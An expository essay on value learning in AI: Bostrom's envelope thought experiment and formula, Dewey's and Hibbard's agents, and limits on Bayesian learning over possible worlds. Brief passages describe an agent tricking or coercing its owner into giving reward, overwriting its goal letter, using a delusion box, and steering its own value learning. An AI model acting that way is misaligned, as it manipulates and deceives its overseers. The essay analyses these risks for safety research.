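# Can an AI agent find out which possible world is actual and then apply a value criterion in it?

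## A value learner that must find out which world is actual

Value learning is a way to give an artificial agent good values without writing those values into its program. The designers specify a condition that the right values have to meet, and the agent works out from evidence which values meet it. The approach appeals to people who work on the safety of advanced AI because writing the values out directly looks so hard. No programming language has a term for happiness, so a programmer who wanted a machine to promote it would have to define it down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. In *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 187), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged that such a definition is out of reach for any plausible human value, at least in a machine meant to become far more intelligent than people.

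The condition usually depends on facts that the designers do not know, so the agent has to find out what sort of world it is in before it can tell what is good there. General intelligence may not be enough for this.

### The letter in the envelope

Bostrom introduces the approach on page 192 with a thought experiment. Someone writes a description of a set of values and seals it in an envelope. The same person then builds an agent with human-level general intelligence and gives it one final goal, to realize the values described in the envelope as fully as it can. The agent has not read the letter, but it can make sensible guesses because it may have seen other things that people write and how people generally behave. For example, the letter is more likely to be about reducing injustice and needless suffering than about covering every lake with plastic shopping bags. The agent acts on its guesses,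 and it has a reason to find out what the letter says because almost any goal is easier to reach once one knows what it is. As the agent learns more, it revises its beliefs about the goal, but the goal itself stays the same.

A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, including every fact that bears on what is valuable. The text on the paper in the envelope differs between some possible worlds. The *actual world* is the possible world the agent is in. The agent never observes a whole world, so it uses its *evidence*, which is everything it has observed, to give each world a probability. The probabilities it gives before taking a piece of evidence into account are its *prior*, and the ones it gives afterwards are its *posterior*. Its *set of worlds*, W, contains every world to which it gives a nonzero probability.

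A *utility function* assigns each possible world a number for how good that world is. A *value criterion*, written V, specifies which utility function is the right one in each possible world. For the envelope, V is "the utility function that the letter describes". V is worded the same way in every world, but the function it picks out varies because the text of the letter varies. In a note on page 293, Bostrom mentions other criteria of this kind: the function that describes a particular person's preferences, the one that some ethical theory implies, and the one that the agent's principal would have wanted after thinking things through.

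The envelope criterion has to refer to the letter as it stood at a particular time. Otherwise, as Bostrom points out on page 193, the agent may conclude that the best way to reach its goal is to overwrite the letter with a value that is easier to satisfy, such as that for every integer there be a larger one, which is already true.

### The formula, with trees and schools

Box 10 of the book, on pages 194 to 196, puts the approach into a single rule. The agent should choose the action

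$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{w\in W}P(w\mid E,y)\sum_{U}U(w)\,P(V(U)\mid w)$$

Here *y* is an action, *w* a possible world, *E* the agent's total evidence and *U* a utility function. V(U) is the claim that U satisfies the value criterion. The claim is needed because only something that can be true or false can have a probability, and a utility function cannot be true or false.

Suppose the author of the letter wrote either that trees are what matters or that schools are. The agent uses what it knows about the author to assign a probability of 0.7 to trees and 0.3 to schools. It has the resources for only one project. The right project is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0. If we ignore every other detail, there are four worlds to consider.

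| Letter | Project carried out | Probability if the agent plants | Probability if the agent builds | Tree function | School function | Right function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trees | trees | 0.7 | 0 | 10 | 0 | tree |
| schools | trees | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | school |
| trees | schools | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 10 | tree |
| schools | schools | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | school |

Bostrom breaks the calculation into five steps. The agent first takes one action, say planting, and computes the probability of each world given its evidence and on the supposition that it plants. Planting does not alter the letter, so the odds on the text stay at 0.7 and 0.3, while every world in which the agent builds a school drops to zero. Second, for each utility function, it computes the probability that the function satisfies V in a given world. In the first row the tree function has probability 1 and the school function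 0; in the second row it is the other way round. Third, it looks up how good each utility function rates the world. Fourth, it multiplies and adds:

$$0.7\,(10\times 1+0\times 0)+0.3\,(10\times 0+0\times 1)=7$$

Fifth, the agent repeats these steps for every other action and performs the one with the highest total, breaking ties by some arbitrary rule. Building scores 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent plants trees.

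In the world of the second row, the agent has planted its trees, and the tree function rates the result at 10. That 10 adds nothing to the total, because the author in that world wrote about schools and so the tree function does not apply. An agent that follows the rule cannot make an outcome good by choosing whichever function rates it highest.

This is also why the second probability in the formula is conditional on *w*. Estimating the probability of each utility function and the success of each project separately, then multiplying them, gives the wrong result whenever the same facts affect both. Suppose the author looked at the soil before writing, and chose trees if the ground was dry and schools if it was wet. Most saplings die in dry ground, so planting there achieves only 4 instead of 10. Planting now scores 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and building still scores 3, so the agent should build. Multiplying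 separate estimates favors planting instead, because the average success of planting is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8, and multiplying that by the 0.7 chance that trees are right gives about 4.1. This score is too high because the average includes healthy trees that grow only in worlds where the letter is about schools.

In the example, each world determines whether U satisfies V, so P(V(U) | w) is always 0 or 1. Bostrom notes on page 293 that this should hold generally if the worlds include all the facts that bear on value. Intermediate probabilities mean that the description of the world is missing something relevant, or that the agent cannot work out what V implies in that world. In the second case, the designers have to give the agent a way to estimate the answer.

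No machine could carry out the procedure as written, because there are too many possible worlds. Bostrom gives the example (p. 11) of worlds that consist of one computer monitor in empty space, with a thousand by a thousand pixels, each permanently on or off. There are 2 to the power of a million such worlds, more than the number of computations that anyone expects to take place in the observable universe. He calls the formula an optimality notion, meaning a standard for judging the approximations that a real agent would have to use.

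### From reward to histories, and from histories to worlds

An agent that maximizes a reward signal would treat the author of the letter differently. *Reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, gives the machine a numerical reward after each action and trains it to collect as much as possible. Over time the agent learns how to get reward, but not that anything else might matter. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for an online reading group on the book, illustrates the contrast with the example of an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". The reward maximizer's goal is to hear the word, so tricking the owner into repeating it works as well as earning it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else that it cares about, and tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable.

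One commenter on that post doubted that there is any difference. They argued that the owner's shout of "friendly" causes an action to count as a positive example, so a machine that gets good at predicting positive examples will discover that coercing the owner works. Another commenter replied that the shout makes the action a training example, but not an instance of what the AI is meant to find. This reply seems right, but it assumes that the agent's hypotheses already treat the shout as evidence of the value. If they treat the shout as the value itself, the machine will discover that coercion works, as the first commenter said. Which of these happens depends on how the designers link each world to the right utility function, not on whether the machine is called a value learner.

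The first formal version of such an agent is three years older than the envelope. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, coined "value learners" for agents that can learn and maximize a utility function they do not know at the start, provided their designers supply an account of what counts as evidence about it. His agent acts and observes in turn, for a fixed number of rounds. The complete record of its actions and observations, from first to last, is its *interaction history*. If *h* stands for a complete history, *h*₀ for the part that has already happened and *y* for the next action, his rule in simplified form is

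$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid h_0,y)\sum_{U}U(h)\,P_2(U\mid h)$$

P₁ is the agent's forecast of how its history will go. P₂ gives the probability of each utility function given a complete history, including the part still to come. *Value learners & wireheading*, a blog post about Dewey's agent, illustrates this with a sandwich drone. The drone should go to the customer's office or his home, depending on where he is, but at first it doesn't know which. The utility function it would use at that moment rates both trips equally, so spending a little effort to locate the customer looks pointless. The drone behaves sensibly only if it rates each plan by the utility function that will be right once the plan is finished, which P₂ makes it do.

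Bostrom reaches his own version through an intermediate design, an agent with one fixed utility function over whole histories. Such a function could penalize histories that show signs of self-deception, so the agent doesn't have to maximize its reward signal. But someone would have to write a suitable function over all possible histories, which he calls "forbiddingly difficult" (p. 195). He thinks it more natural to assign utilities to possible worlds. In his note on Dewey (p. 291), he presents the result as Dewey's rule with some dependencies made explicit and simpler notation.

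The utility functions of Dewey's agent take only its history as input, so by the end of its life the agent has all the information they need. A grove on a hillside that it never visits can count only through the reports that reach it. In Bostrom's version the grove itself counts, and the agent may never learn whether the trees are there. Dewey's designers have to specify which strings of observations favour which utility functions, whereas Bostrom's can write a criterion about letters, people or trees and rely on the agent's knowledge of the world to connect these with its sensor data. The agent therefore takes over some of the designers' work, and may do it badly.

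Bill Hibbard (2012) proposed a similar approach in *Model-based Utility Functions*, shortly after Dewey's paper. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility on the model instead of on the observations. He wanted to solve a problem raised by Ring and Orseau, who had argued that reward maximizers and several other agents would choose to use a "delusion box", an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Hibbard gives his dogs as a counterexample. They are out of his sight, and he believes that they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, and altering what he sees would not help them.

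Hibbard's agent picks the most probable model of its environment and is then uncertain only about what is happening inside that model, whereas Bostrom's rule takes every possible world into account. If "the author loves trees" and "the author loves schools" belong to separate models, Hibbard's agent would drop the less probable one and value planting at 10, while Bostrom's would value it at 7. Hibbard acknowledged that the designers have to describe what they care about, by text, pictures or any other specification, before the agent has learned its model, and that the specification may then match nothing in the model. In that case the agent fails or keeps looking.

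Theorists still work with utility functions over histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Cole Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent reward maximizer that Marcus Hutter published in 2000, to a wide class of utility functions over interaction histories. Some hypotheses in the agent's beliefs predict only the beginning of a history. If a break in prediction means the agent's death, one must decide what a history that stops is worth. Sums of reward hide this choice, because the standard calculation puts everything after the end at zero. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step, or go for 2 and accept an even chance each time that everything ends. With zero after the end and the paper's discounting, the cautious policy is worth 1 and the greedy one 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter know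 of no strong argument that such breaks correspond to real chances of death, and they develop another reading, in which a break expresses ignorance. For an agent whose letter is about trees, zero would be an odd value in any case, because the trees go on growing after the agent has stopped and a utility function over worlds can count them.

### What the designers supply and what the agent supplies

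Bostrom's approach assumes that an AI that represents the value criterion V well enough could in principle use "its general intelligence to gather information" on which worlds are most likely to be actual (p. 196). For each serious candidate, the AI would then work out which utility function meets V there. Bostrom regards it as a virtue of the formalism that the designers supply V and leave the agent to find the facts, since this isolates the representation of V as the key challenge.

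The designers have to supply the goal because an AI may understand people perfectly well and still not care about what it understands. Bostrom points out on the same page that a superintelligence could know exactly what the letter's writer meant and be indifferent to it. More intelligence would not remove the indifference. The AI can probably acquire factual knowledge itself, since finding out what is true is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. It would be strange to hand-code a machine's beliefs about soil or handwriting when it could soon know more about both than its makers.

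How much the agent must work out for itself depends on the criterion. The letter is close to the easiest case, since it is one object in a known place with a text that the agent could read. Bostrom discusses two criteria, on pages 198 to 200, that are harder in different ways. Under the "Hail Mary" approach, as he calls it, the AI is to do what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want it to do. It need never make contact with them, so its judgment of what is valuable would rest on its estimates of civilizations it cannot observe. The other criterion, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines the utility function as whatever a mathematically specified human brain would produce after working with an idealized computer that has as much memory and processing power as it needs. Once the agent has that specification, the answer is the same in every possible world, so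 the agent cannot find it by observation and would need a calculation too large to carry out. Most criteria that people would want, such as one that refers to human preferences, need both observation and calculation.

The agent's share also includes more than the phrase "gather information" suggests. Bostrom himself goes through several of the formula's terms in his notes and finds an unsolved problem in nearly every one. The procedure could fail at any of these points:

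- **The set of worlds.** The actual world may not be in W at all, a worry that Bostrom raises on page 292.
- **The prior.** An agent can update on its evidence without a mistake and still end up far from the truth, if it began with poor enough probabilities.
- **The accuracy of the agent's beliefs.** Bostrom's reason for trusting them, on page 293, is that a system with very poor ones would not be dangerous, but beliefs good enough for getting things done may still be wrong about what matters morally.
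- **Observationally equivalent worlds.** Two worlds may give the same probability to everything the agent will observe, given how it acts, while V picks out different utility functions in them.
- **Self-locating uncertainty.** The agent may know every fact about the world and still not know who, where or when in it it is.
- **The gathering of evidence.** An agent that is still learning its values may have a motive to steer the learning, as Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, showed for some types of agent.
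- **The application of V.** The agent's *ontology*, the kinds of thing in terms of which it describes the world, may contain nothing that answers to the terms of the criterion.
- **The utility functions.** The right one may be missing from the list, or the numbers may not be comparable: if the school function ran to 30 instead of 10, building would score 9 and beat planting, with no change in the evidence.

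## Which possible worlds the agent can consider

An agent can shift probability among the worlds in W, but no observation can add a world to the set. This follows from *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

$$P(w\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(E)}$$

If the prior P(w) is zero, the posterior is zero whatever the agent observes. Suppose the letter in the envelope is about hospitals, but the agent gave probability only to worlds with letters about trees or schools. The agent could read page after page in the author's diary about the state of the local hospital and still give zero probability to a letter about hospitals.

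In a note on page 292, Bostrom discusses how to choose W, the set of possible worlds. He gives the example of a W that contains all worlds made of a certain kind of spacetime and the particles of today's standard model of physics. This set may be too small, because it leaves out the actual world if that model is wrong or incomplete. Nineteenth-century scientists who built W from their own physics would probably have left out non-Euclidean spacetime, the many-worlds version of quantum theory and the hypothesis that people live in a computer simulation. Bostrom gives all of these a substantial probability today, and he thinks it plausible that the present generation is overlooking other possibilities. Even a set with every possible physical universe might lack worlds in which facts about consciousness do not follow from facts about physics. An agent could do excellent engineering without considering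 such worlds, but if its value criterion mentions suffering, leaving them out could cause it to make serious mistakes.

Bostrom points out that an agent that considers every possible world may have technical difficulty assigning probabilities, because the set is very large. At most *n* worlds can have a probability of 1/*n* or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. We can therefore list all the worlds with positive probability, starting with those at 1/2 or more, then those at 1/3 or more, and so on. If the worlds are all the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, there are too many to list, so every prior gives nearly all of them zero probability. A statistician who estimates the bias of a coin avoids this problem by assigning probability to intervals instead of single values. This works because coins with nearly the same bias behave in nearly the same way, whereas two sequences may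 agree for a thousand steps and then diverge permanently. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, make the same point about the set of all strategies in an infinite game, which is usually too large for a useful prior.

Bostrom suggests an open-ended ontology, which the AI would extend by the principles people use to decide whether to recognize a new kind of possibility. He does not say what those principles are.

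### What the agent believes if the actual world is missing

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where beliefs end up when the truth is not among the hypotheses. His theorem covers repeated, independent observations from one source, under some technical conditions. As the observations accumulate, the agent's belief concentrates on the members of its set that come closest to the truth in *relative entropy*. If outcome *x* really has probability *q(x)* and a member of the set gives it *p(x)*, the relative entropy is

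$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

This is the average number of bits by which one observation favors the truth over that member.

Suppose the letter's author makes one charitable gift a month. In the agent's tree worlds, each gift goes to forestry with probability 0.8 and otherwise to education. In its school worlds, the probability of forestry is 0.3. The agent initially assigns probability 0.7 to the tree worlds and 0.3 to the school worlds. In the actual world, the letter is about hospitals, but the author gives to whichever friend asks, so each gift goes to forestry with probability 0.6 and otherwise to education. The relative entropy from the actual gift distribution to the agent's is 0.15 bits for the tree worlds and 0.28 bits for the school worlds.

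A gift to forestry multiplies the odds on trees by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and a gift to education multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Ten typical gifts, six to forestry and four to education, multiply the odds by 2.4. After a hundred gifts in the same proportions, the odds on trees are about 14,600 to 1. Although the agent has updated correctly, it is practically certain of something false.

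A person looking at the same record might well become suspicious, because 60 or fewer forestry gifts in a hundred would occur about four times in a million if forestry had a probability of 0.8. But Bayes' rule only compares the members of W with each other, and the school worlds fit the record even worse, so more evidence of the same kind will make the agent more confident.

If two of the possible worlds an agent considers are equally close to the truth, its beliefs may never settle. For example, an agent might observe tosses of a fair coin but consider only two probabilities of heads, 1/4 and 3/4. Each head triples the odds on 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. Starting from even odds, a lead of ten heads gives odds of about 59,000 to 1. Over a long series of tosses, heads and tails will each repeatedly lead by more than ten, so the agent will keep switching between being nearly certain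 of one false value and of the other.

Relative entropy measures how well a world predicts observations. The world in W that best predicts the author's gifts may be quite wrong about the letter, which is what V refers to.

### All computable environments

The most ambitious remedy is to let W contain every computable environment. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation after any history, and it is computable if a program can calculate these probabilities to any desired precision. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a weighted average over programs, known as a *mixture*. Since programs are finite strings of symbols, one can list them all and assign each a positive weight, usually giving shorter programs more weight.

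According to Sterkenburg's critical survey *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), if a computable environment generates the data, the predictions of a mixture over all computable environments converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that the set of computable environments includes "essentially any conceivable natural environment". They appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, on which a computer can carry out any precisely described procedure. Sterkenburg answers that their claim needs a further thesis, that nature itself is computable, which is hard to evaluate. The convergence guarantee also covers only observations. This version of W represents each world by what the agent would observe there, and it includes the rest of the world only if the program that generates those observations happens to describe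 it.

No machine can use this mixture. The reason goes back to 1963, when the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam required a method of prediction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can do both.

The proof constructs an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s from any computable method that gives a probability for the next symbol. The method is first run before any symbol has appeared. If it gives 1 a probability above one half, the first symbol is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Each later symbol is chosen by running the method on the sequence so far and applying the same test. For example, the method could be Laplace's rule, which after *k* ones among *n* symbols gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next symbol is 1.

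| Symbols so far | Probability of 1 under Laplace's rule | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence follows a simple alternating pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the next symbol a probability above one half. A programmer could add a check for alternation, but the improved method would also be computable, so the recipe would produce a different sequence that it fails to predict. Each such sequence is computable, because the recipe needs only the method and a comparison with one half. A Bayesian agent that had given the sequence any positive prior would have learned to predict it, so every agent a computer can run has left at least one computable environment out of W.

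*Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) examines the best-known attempt to escape Putnam's argument. In the version of Solomonoff's theory that Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, W contains every program, including those that stop predicting after a while. A computer can approximate the values of the mixture over this larger set from below, and the mixture itself belongs to the set. But to predict the next symbol, the agent has to divide one such value by another, and its estimate of the quotient may go up and down as the computation continues. The estimates converge, which makes the quotient *limit-computable*, but the agent can never tell how close they are to the limit.

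An agent that has to act by a deadline must stop the computation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the agent and its stopping rule are together computable, so Putnam's recipe applies to them. Sterkenburg therefore agrees with Putnam that there is no universal learning machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, likewise concludes that no computable approximation behaves in the long run as Solomonoff's priors do. A wide set of hypotheses is still better than a narrow one, since an agent can learn whatever is in the set. But Sterkenburg remarks that the advice to approximate the universal mixture amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather have designers think hard about the assumptions built into their learning system and where those assumptions hold.

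### An agent that is part of its world

Carnap did not think that odd sequences mattered much. When Putnam gave the example of a law on which the objects in prime-numbered positions are red, Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider it. A sequence built to defeat one particular prediction program is harder to dismiss, because other agents may have a reason to produce it. In *matching pennies*, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If the player who wants them to differ can run the opponent's prediction program, that player only has to show the side that the program rates as less likely.

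The problem arises even without an opponent. Bostrom notes that a real agent's "brain" is part of physical reality, so a complete world includes the agent's own computations. W must then contain a world in which a machine is calculating with the whole of W. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that Bayesian agents usually fail to meet this requirement, because they need more computing power than the environments they consider.

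Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability to what the other players actually do. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if players in an infinitely repeated game meet this condition and always choose the best response to their beliefs, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The hard part is finding a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

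Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players do well if both cooperate but each can gain in a single round by defecting. One set of strategies contains all those that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's fixed round, the best response is also in this set. If the set also includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside the set, in which case two players who reason well will each do something the other had considered impossible.

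Their solution gives every program access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program, on this input, output 1 with a probability above *p*?" The program may itself use the oracle, so one can write a program that queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then outputs the opposite of what the oracle answers. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability is exactly *p*. Here it answers yes or no with equal chances, so the program outputs 1 with probability one half and neither answer is false. With the oracle, Putnam's recipe produces a coin toss, for which a prediction of one half is correct.

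Programs with such an oracle can compute all the ordinary computable environments, the mixture over every environment they can compute, and the agents that use that mixture. So an agent can give positive probability to a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself.

A reflective oracle is limit-computable but not computable. An algorithm can approach one by filling in a table of answers. At stage *k*, the table covers the first *k* questions, with probabilities in steps of 2⁻ᵏ, and the algorithm runs each program for *k* steps to check whether the table is consistent so far. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back and tries another table. At stage 10 there are already about 10³⁰ possible tables. The search eventually settles, but nobody can tell when. All the agents must also share one oracle, as if they had agreed beforehand on how to settle every self-referential question.

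Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended the result. The 2016 paper had not properly proved it for Kalai and Lehrer's own setting, in which Bayesian players know the game they are playing, and the new proof does. They also explain why earlier impossibility theorems do not apply. One of these theorems relies on the fact that rational players of matching pennies toss a coin only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value for them. Tiny random changes to the payoffs destroy the tie, so the players stop tossing coins and either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. In the new construction, arbitrary changes of this sort cannot occur, and the oracle can complete the predictions of programs that never halt so that the two values are exactly equal. Such an exact balance is unlikely in physical machines.

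A grain of truth is also not enough if the players do not know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who both have the actual game in their sets, but whose priors make any departure from routine look likely to end in zero reward forever. One keeps playing heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds. The other always plays heads and wins one third. The second player could do much better, but never tries. *Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. An agent using it draws one environment at random from the posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If all players do this, the probability that each one's strategy is nearly a best response approaches 1. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

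### Hypotheses that leave something open

So far, each possible world has had to specify every detail of what the agent will observe. A hypothesis could instead predict only some of those details. The programs that stop predicting partway are hypotheses of this kind, and Wyeth and Hutter explain that they are hard to avoid because no algorithm can filter them out in advance. If we interpret the missing predictions as ignorance rather than the agent's death, such a program corresponds to a *credal set* containing every probability distribution compatible with its predictions.

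Suppose a hypothesis gives planted trees a probability of 0.5 of thriving and 0.2 of dying, and leaves the remaining 0.3 open. If thriving trees are worth 10 and dead ones 0, planting is worth anything from 5 to 8. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1, which gives the lowest value in the range. An agent that could instead build a school worth 6 for certain would therefore choose the school, although dividing the open 0.3 evenly would put planting at 6.5. They concede that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism. But although the worst-case value isn't computable, a computer can approach it from below for a wide class of utility functions. This is not generally possible if the open probability is read as the chance that the agent dies and rewards can be negative.

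Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis might be that every even-numbered observation is 0, with no claim about the odd-numbered ones. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to predict the odd ones as well. If all its hypotheses are wrong about them, it may discard the correct rule for the even ones because another hypothesis fits the odd ones better. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep the rule. It judges each plan by the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows.

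Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) treats a simple case in which an agent chooses repeatedly among several options. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) goes further by letting an adversary pick any distribution from the true hypothesis's set at each step and react to the agent's past choices. The paper proves limits on the agent's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of what it could have secured by knowing the right hypothesis from the start. It does not address how to compute the agent's choices efficiently. The guarantee requires that some hypothesis the agent considers be true, though that hypothesis need not describe the world completely. This is a much weaker condition than having the whole actual world in W, but the agent cannot ensure that it holds.

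Worst-case reasoning helps less when the agent is ignorant about values. Suppose the agent has no idea whether the letter's writer requested trees or schools. Planting and building are each worth 0 in the worst case. If the agent may toss a coin to choose between them, its expected value is 5 whichever was requested, so the coin toss is best under the worst-case rule. This is reasonable when there are only two possible requests. But if the writer may have requested something the agent has never thought of, every choice, including the coin toss, is worth 0 in the worst case, and the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another.

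### Adding worlds later

People seldom list every possibility in advance. They think of new ones when events force them to, and economists and philosophers have tried to say how beliefs should then change.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) starts from the story of a British governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras for the money, some of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. Nothing the governor had considered possible could explain this. He cannot update his beliefs with Bayes' rule, because that would mean dividing by the probability he had given to what he observed, which is zero. Halpern and colleagues replace the single prior with a *conditional probability system*, which specifies what the agent would believe given any set of models that the evidence might leave, including models it had given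 probability zero. The governor can then move to a model in which people respond to the bounty.

The system guarantees that the agent's beliefs will be coherent, though not necessarily true, after any surprise that some model in the larger set can explain. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that prays every morning so that the sun will rise. The sun always rises and nobody skips a prayer to test the belief, so nothing contradicts it. The agent also draws its new models from a finite set that the theorists have written down, with all the variables that could matter. It looks for new models only after seeing evidence to which it gave probability zero. The hundred charitable gifts would not prompt it to look, because 60 gifts to forestry are extremely unlikely in the tree worlds but not impossible.

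In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule for truly new possibilities. Under this rule, an agent that discovers a possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If our agent learns that letters about hospitals exist and gives them a probability of 0.4, the probability of trees falls from 0.7 to 0.42 and that of schools from 0.3 to 0.18, which keeps the ratio at 7 to 3. The calculation takes very little computing time. But the rule does not determine the 0.4, and keeping the ratio is sometimes wrong. If the agent discovers hospitals by learning that the author is a doctor who suffers from hay fever, the probability of trees should fall by a larger proportion than that of schools.

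Putnam thought that his argument does not apply to science because scientists keep proposing theories. In his account, they adopt the first theory on the list of proposals that is consistent with the data, and this method will find the true hypothesis if it is computable and somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that the comparison is unfair because Putnam's method leaves open where the proposals come from. Once a definite program generates them, the whole procedure is computable, and the recipe in Putnam's argument produces a sequence that the procedure never learns.

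The same reply applies to Bostrom's open-ended ontology. An AI that extends its ontology by a fixed program can add worlds forever and still miss some computable environment. It could also take suggestions from people, who might mention hospitals, but it would then depend on what they happen to think of and would need a version of V that applies to the worlds they add.

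## How evidence shifts belief between worlds

If the actual world is in W, evidence can raise its probability, even from a very low starting point. This is easiest to follow for two worlds at a time. Dividing Bayes' rule for one world by the same rule for another removes the term P(E) and leaves

$$\frac{P(w_1\mid E)}{P(w_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid w_1)}{P(E\mid w_2)}$$

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence in one world divided by its probability in the other. The agent multiplies its old odds by this ratio to get the new ones. Each further observation multiplies the odds again, so adding base-2 logarithms is more convenient. An observation that is twice as probable in one world as in the other then counts as one *bit* of evidence.

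Suppose the agent thinks the letter is a million times more likely to be about trees than about hospitals. Each month it learns something about the author that is twice as likely if the letter is about hospitals as if it is about trees, such as that the author spent another afternoon volunteering on a ward. After 10 months the odds against hospitals have dropped to about 1,000 to 1. After 20 months they are roughly even, because 2 to the power of 20 is slightly over a million. After 30 months they are more than 1,000 to 1 in favor.

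The strength of evidence usually varies from one observation to the next, but relative entropy gives its average. Suppose each of the author's gifts goes to forestry with probability 0.8 if the letter is about trees, and 0.3 if it is about schools. If the letter is about trees, the average gift then provides 0.77 bits of evidence for the tree worlds over the school worlds, and about 26 gifts would bring odds of a million to one against the tree worlds to even. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.50, it would take about 69,000 gifts. If two worlds make identical predictions, no amount of evidence changes the odds between them.

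Evidence can also favor a false hypothesis for a while, though rarely by much. If a hypothesis is true, the chance that its odds against a given rival ever fall to a thousandth of their starting value is at most one in a thousand. This is because the likelihood ratio in favor of the rival, averaged over the evidence the true hypothesis might produce, never exceeds 1.

### A limit on the total error

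An agent with many worlds in W predicts with a mixture of their forecasts, weighted by their current probabilities. The term P(E) in Bayes' rule is the probability that this mixture gives to the whole of the evidence:

$$P(E)=\sum_{w\in W}P(w)\,P(E\mid w)$$

Let w\* be the actual world. It supplies one of the terms in the sum, and no term is negative, so

$$P(E)\ \ge\ P(w^{*})\,P(E\mid w^{*})$$

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, call this property dominance and treat it as the most important one that a mixture has. Rearranging the inequality and taking natural logarithms gives

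$$\ln\frac{P(E\mid w^{*})}{P(E)}\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{P(w^{*})}$$

Now let E be a series of *n* observations. The probability of the series is the product of the probabilities of each observation given the earlier ones, so the logarithm on the left splits into a sum with one term per observation. If we average over everything that the actual world might produce, the term for step *t* becomes the expected relative entropy between the correct forecast and the agent's forecast at that step. Calling this D*ₜ*, we get

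$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}D_t\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{P(w^{*})}$$

The right-hand side does not grow with *n*, so it limits the total error over the agent's whole future. No D*ₜ* is negative, so errors at different steps cannot cancel, and they must approach zero for the total to stay finite.

For a world that starts at one in a million, the limit is 13.8, which in base 2 is the same 20 bits as before. If each observation has two possible outcomes, a forecast that is off by 0.1 uses up at least 0.02 of the limit, so the agent can expect to make at most about 690 errors of that size, however long it runs. The proof makes no assumption about the other worlds in W, and the observations need not be independent of each other. Chernov and colleagues add that a similar limit holds for decisions. Suppose an agent chooses at each step by its forecast and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. Half the squared difference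 between its expected loss and that of an agent who knows w\*, summed over all steps, is also at most ln(1/P(w\*)).

The designer of a value learner can therefore be wrong about nearly everything in the prior and still get an agent that soon predicts well, provided the prior gave some weight to the actual world.

### Weighting worlds by the length of their programs

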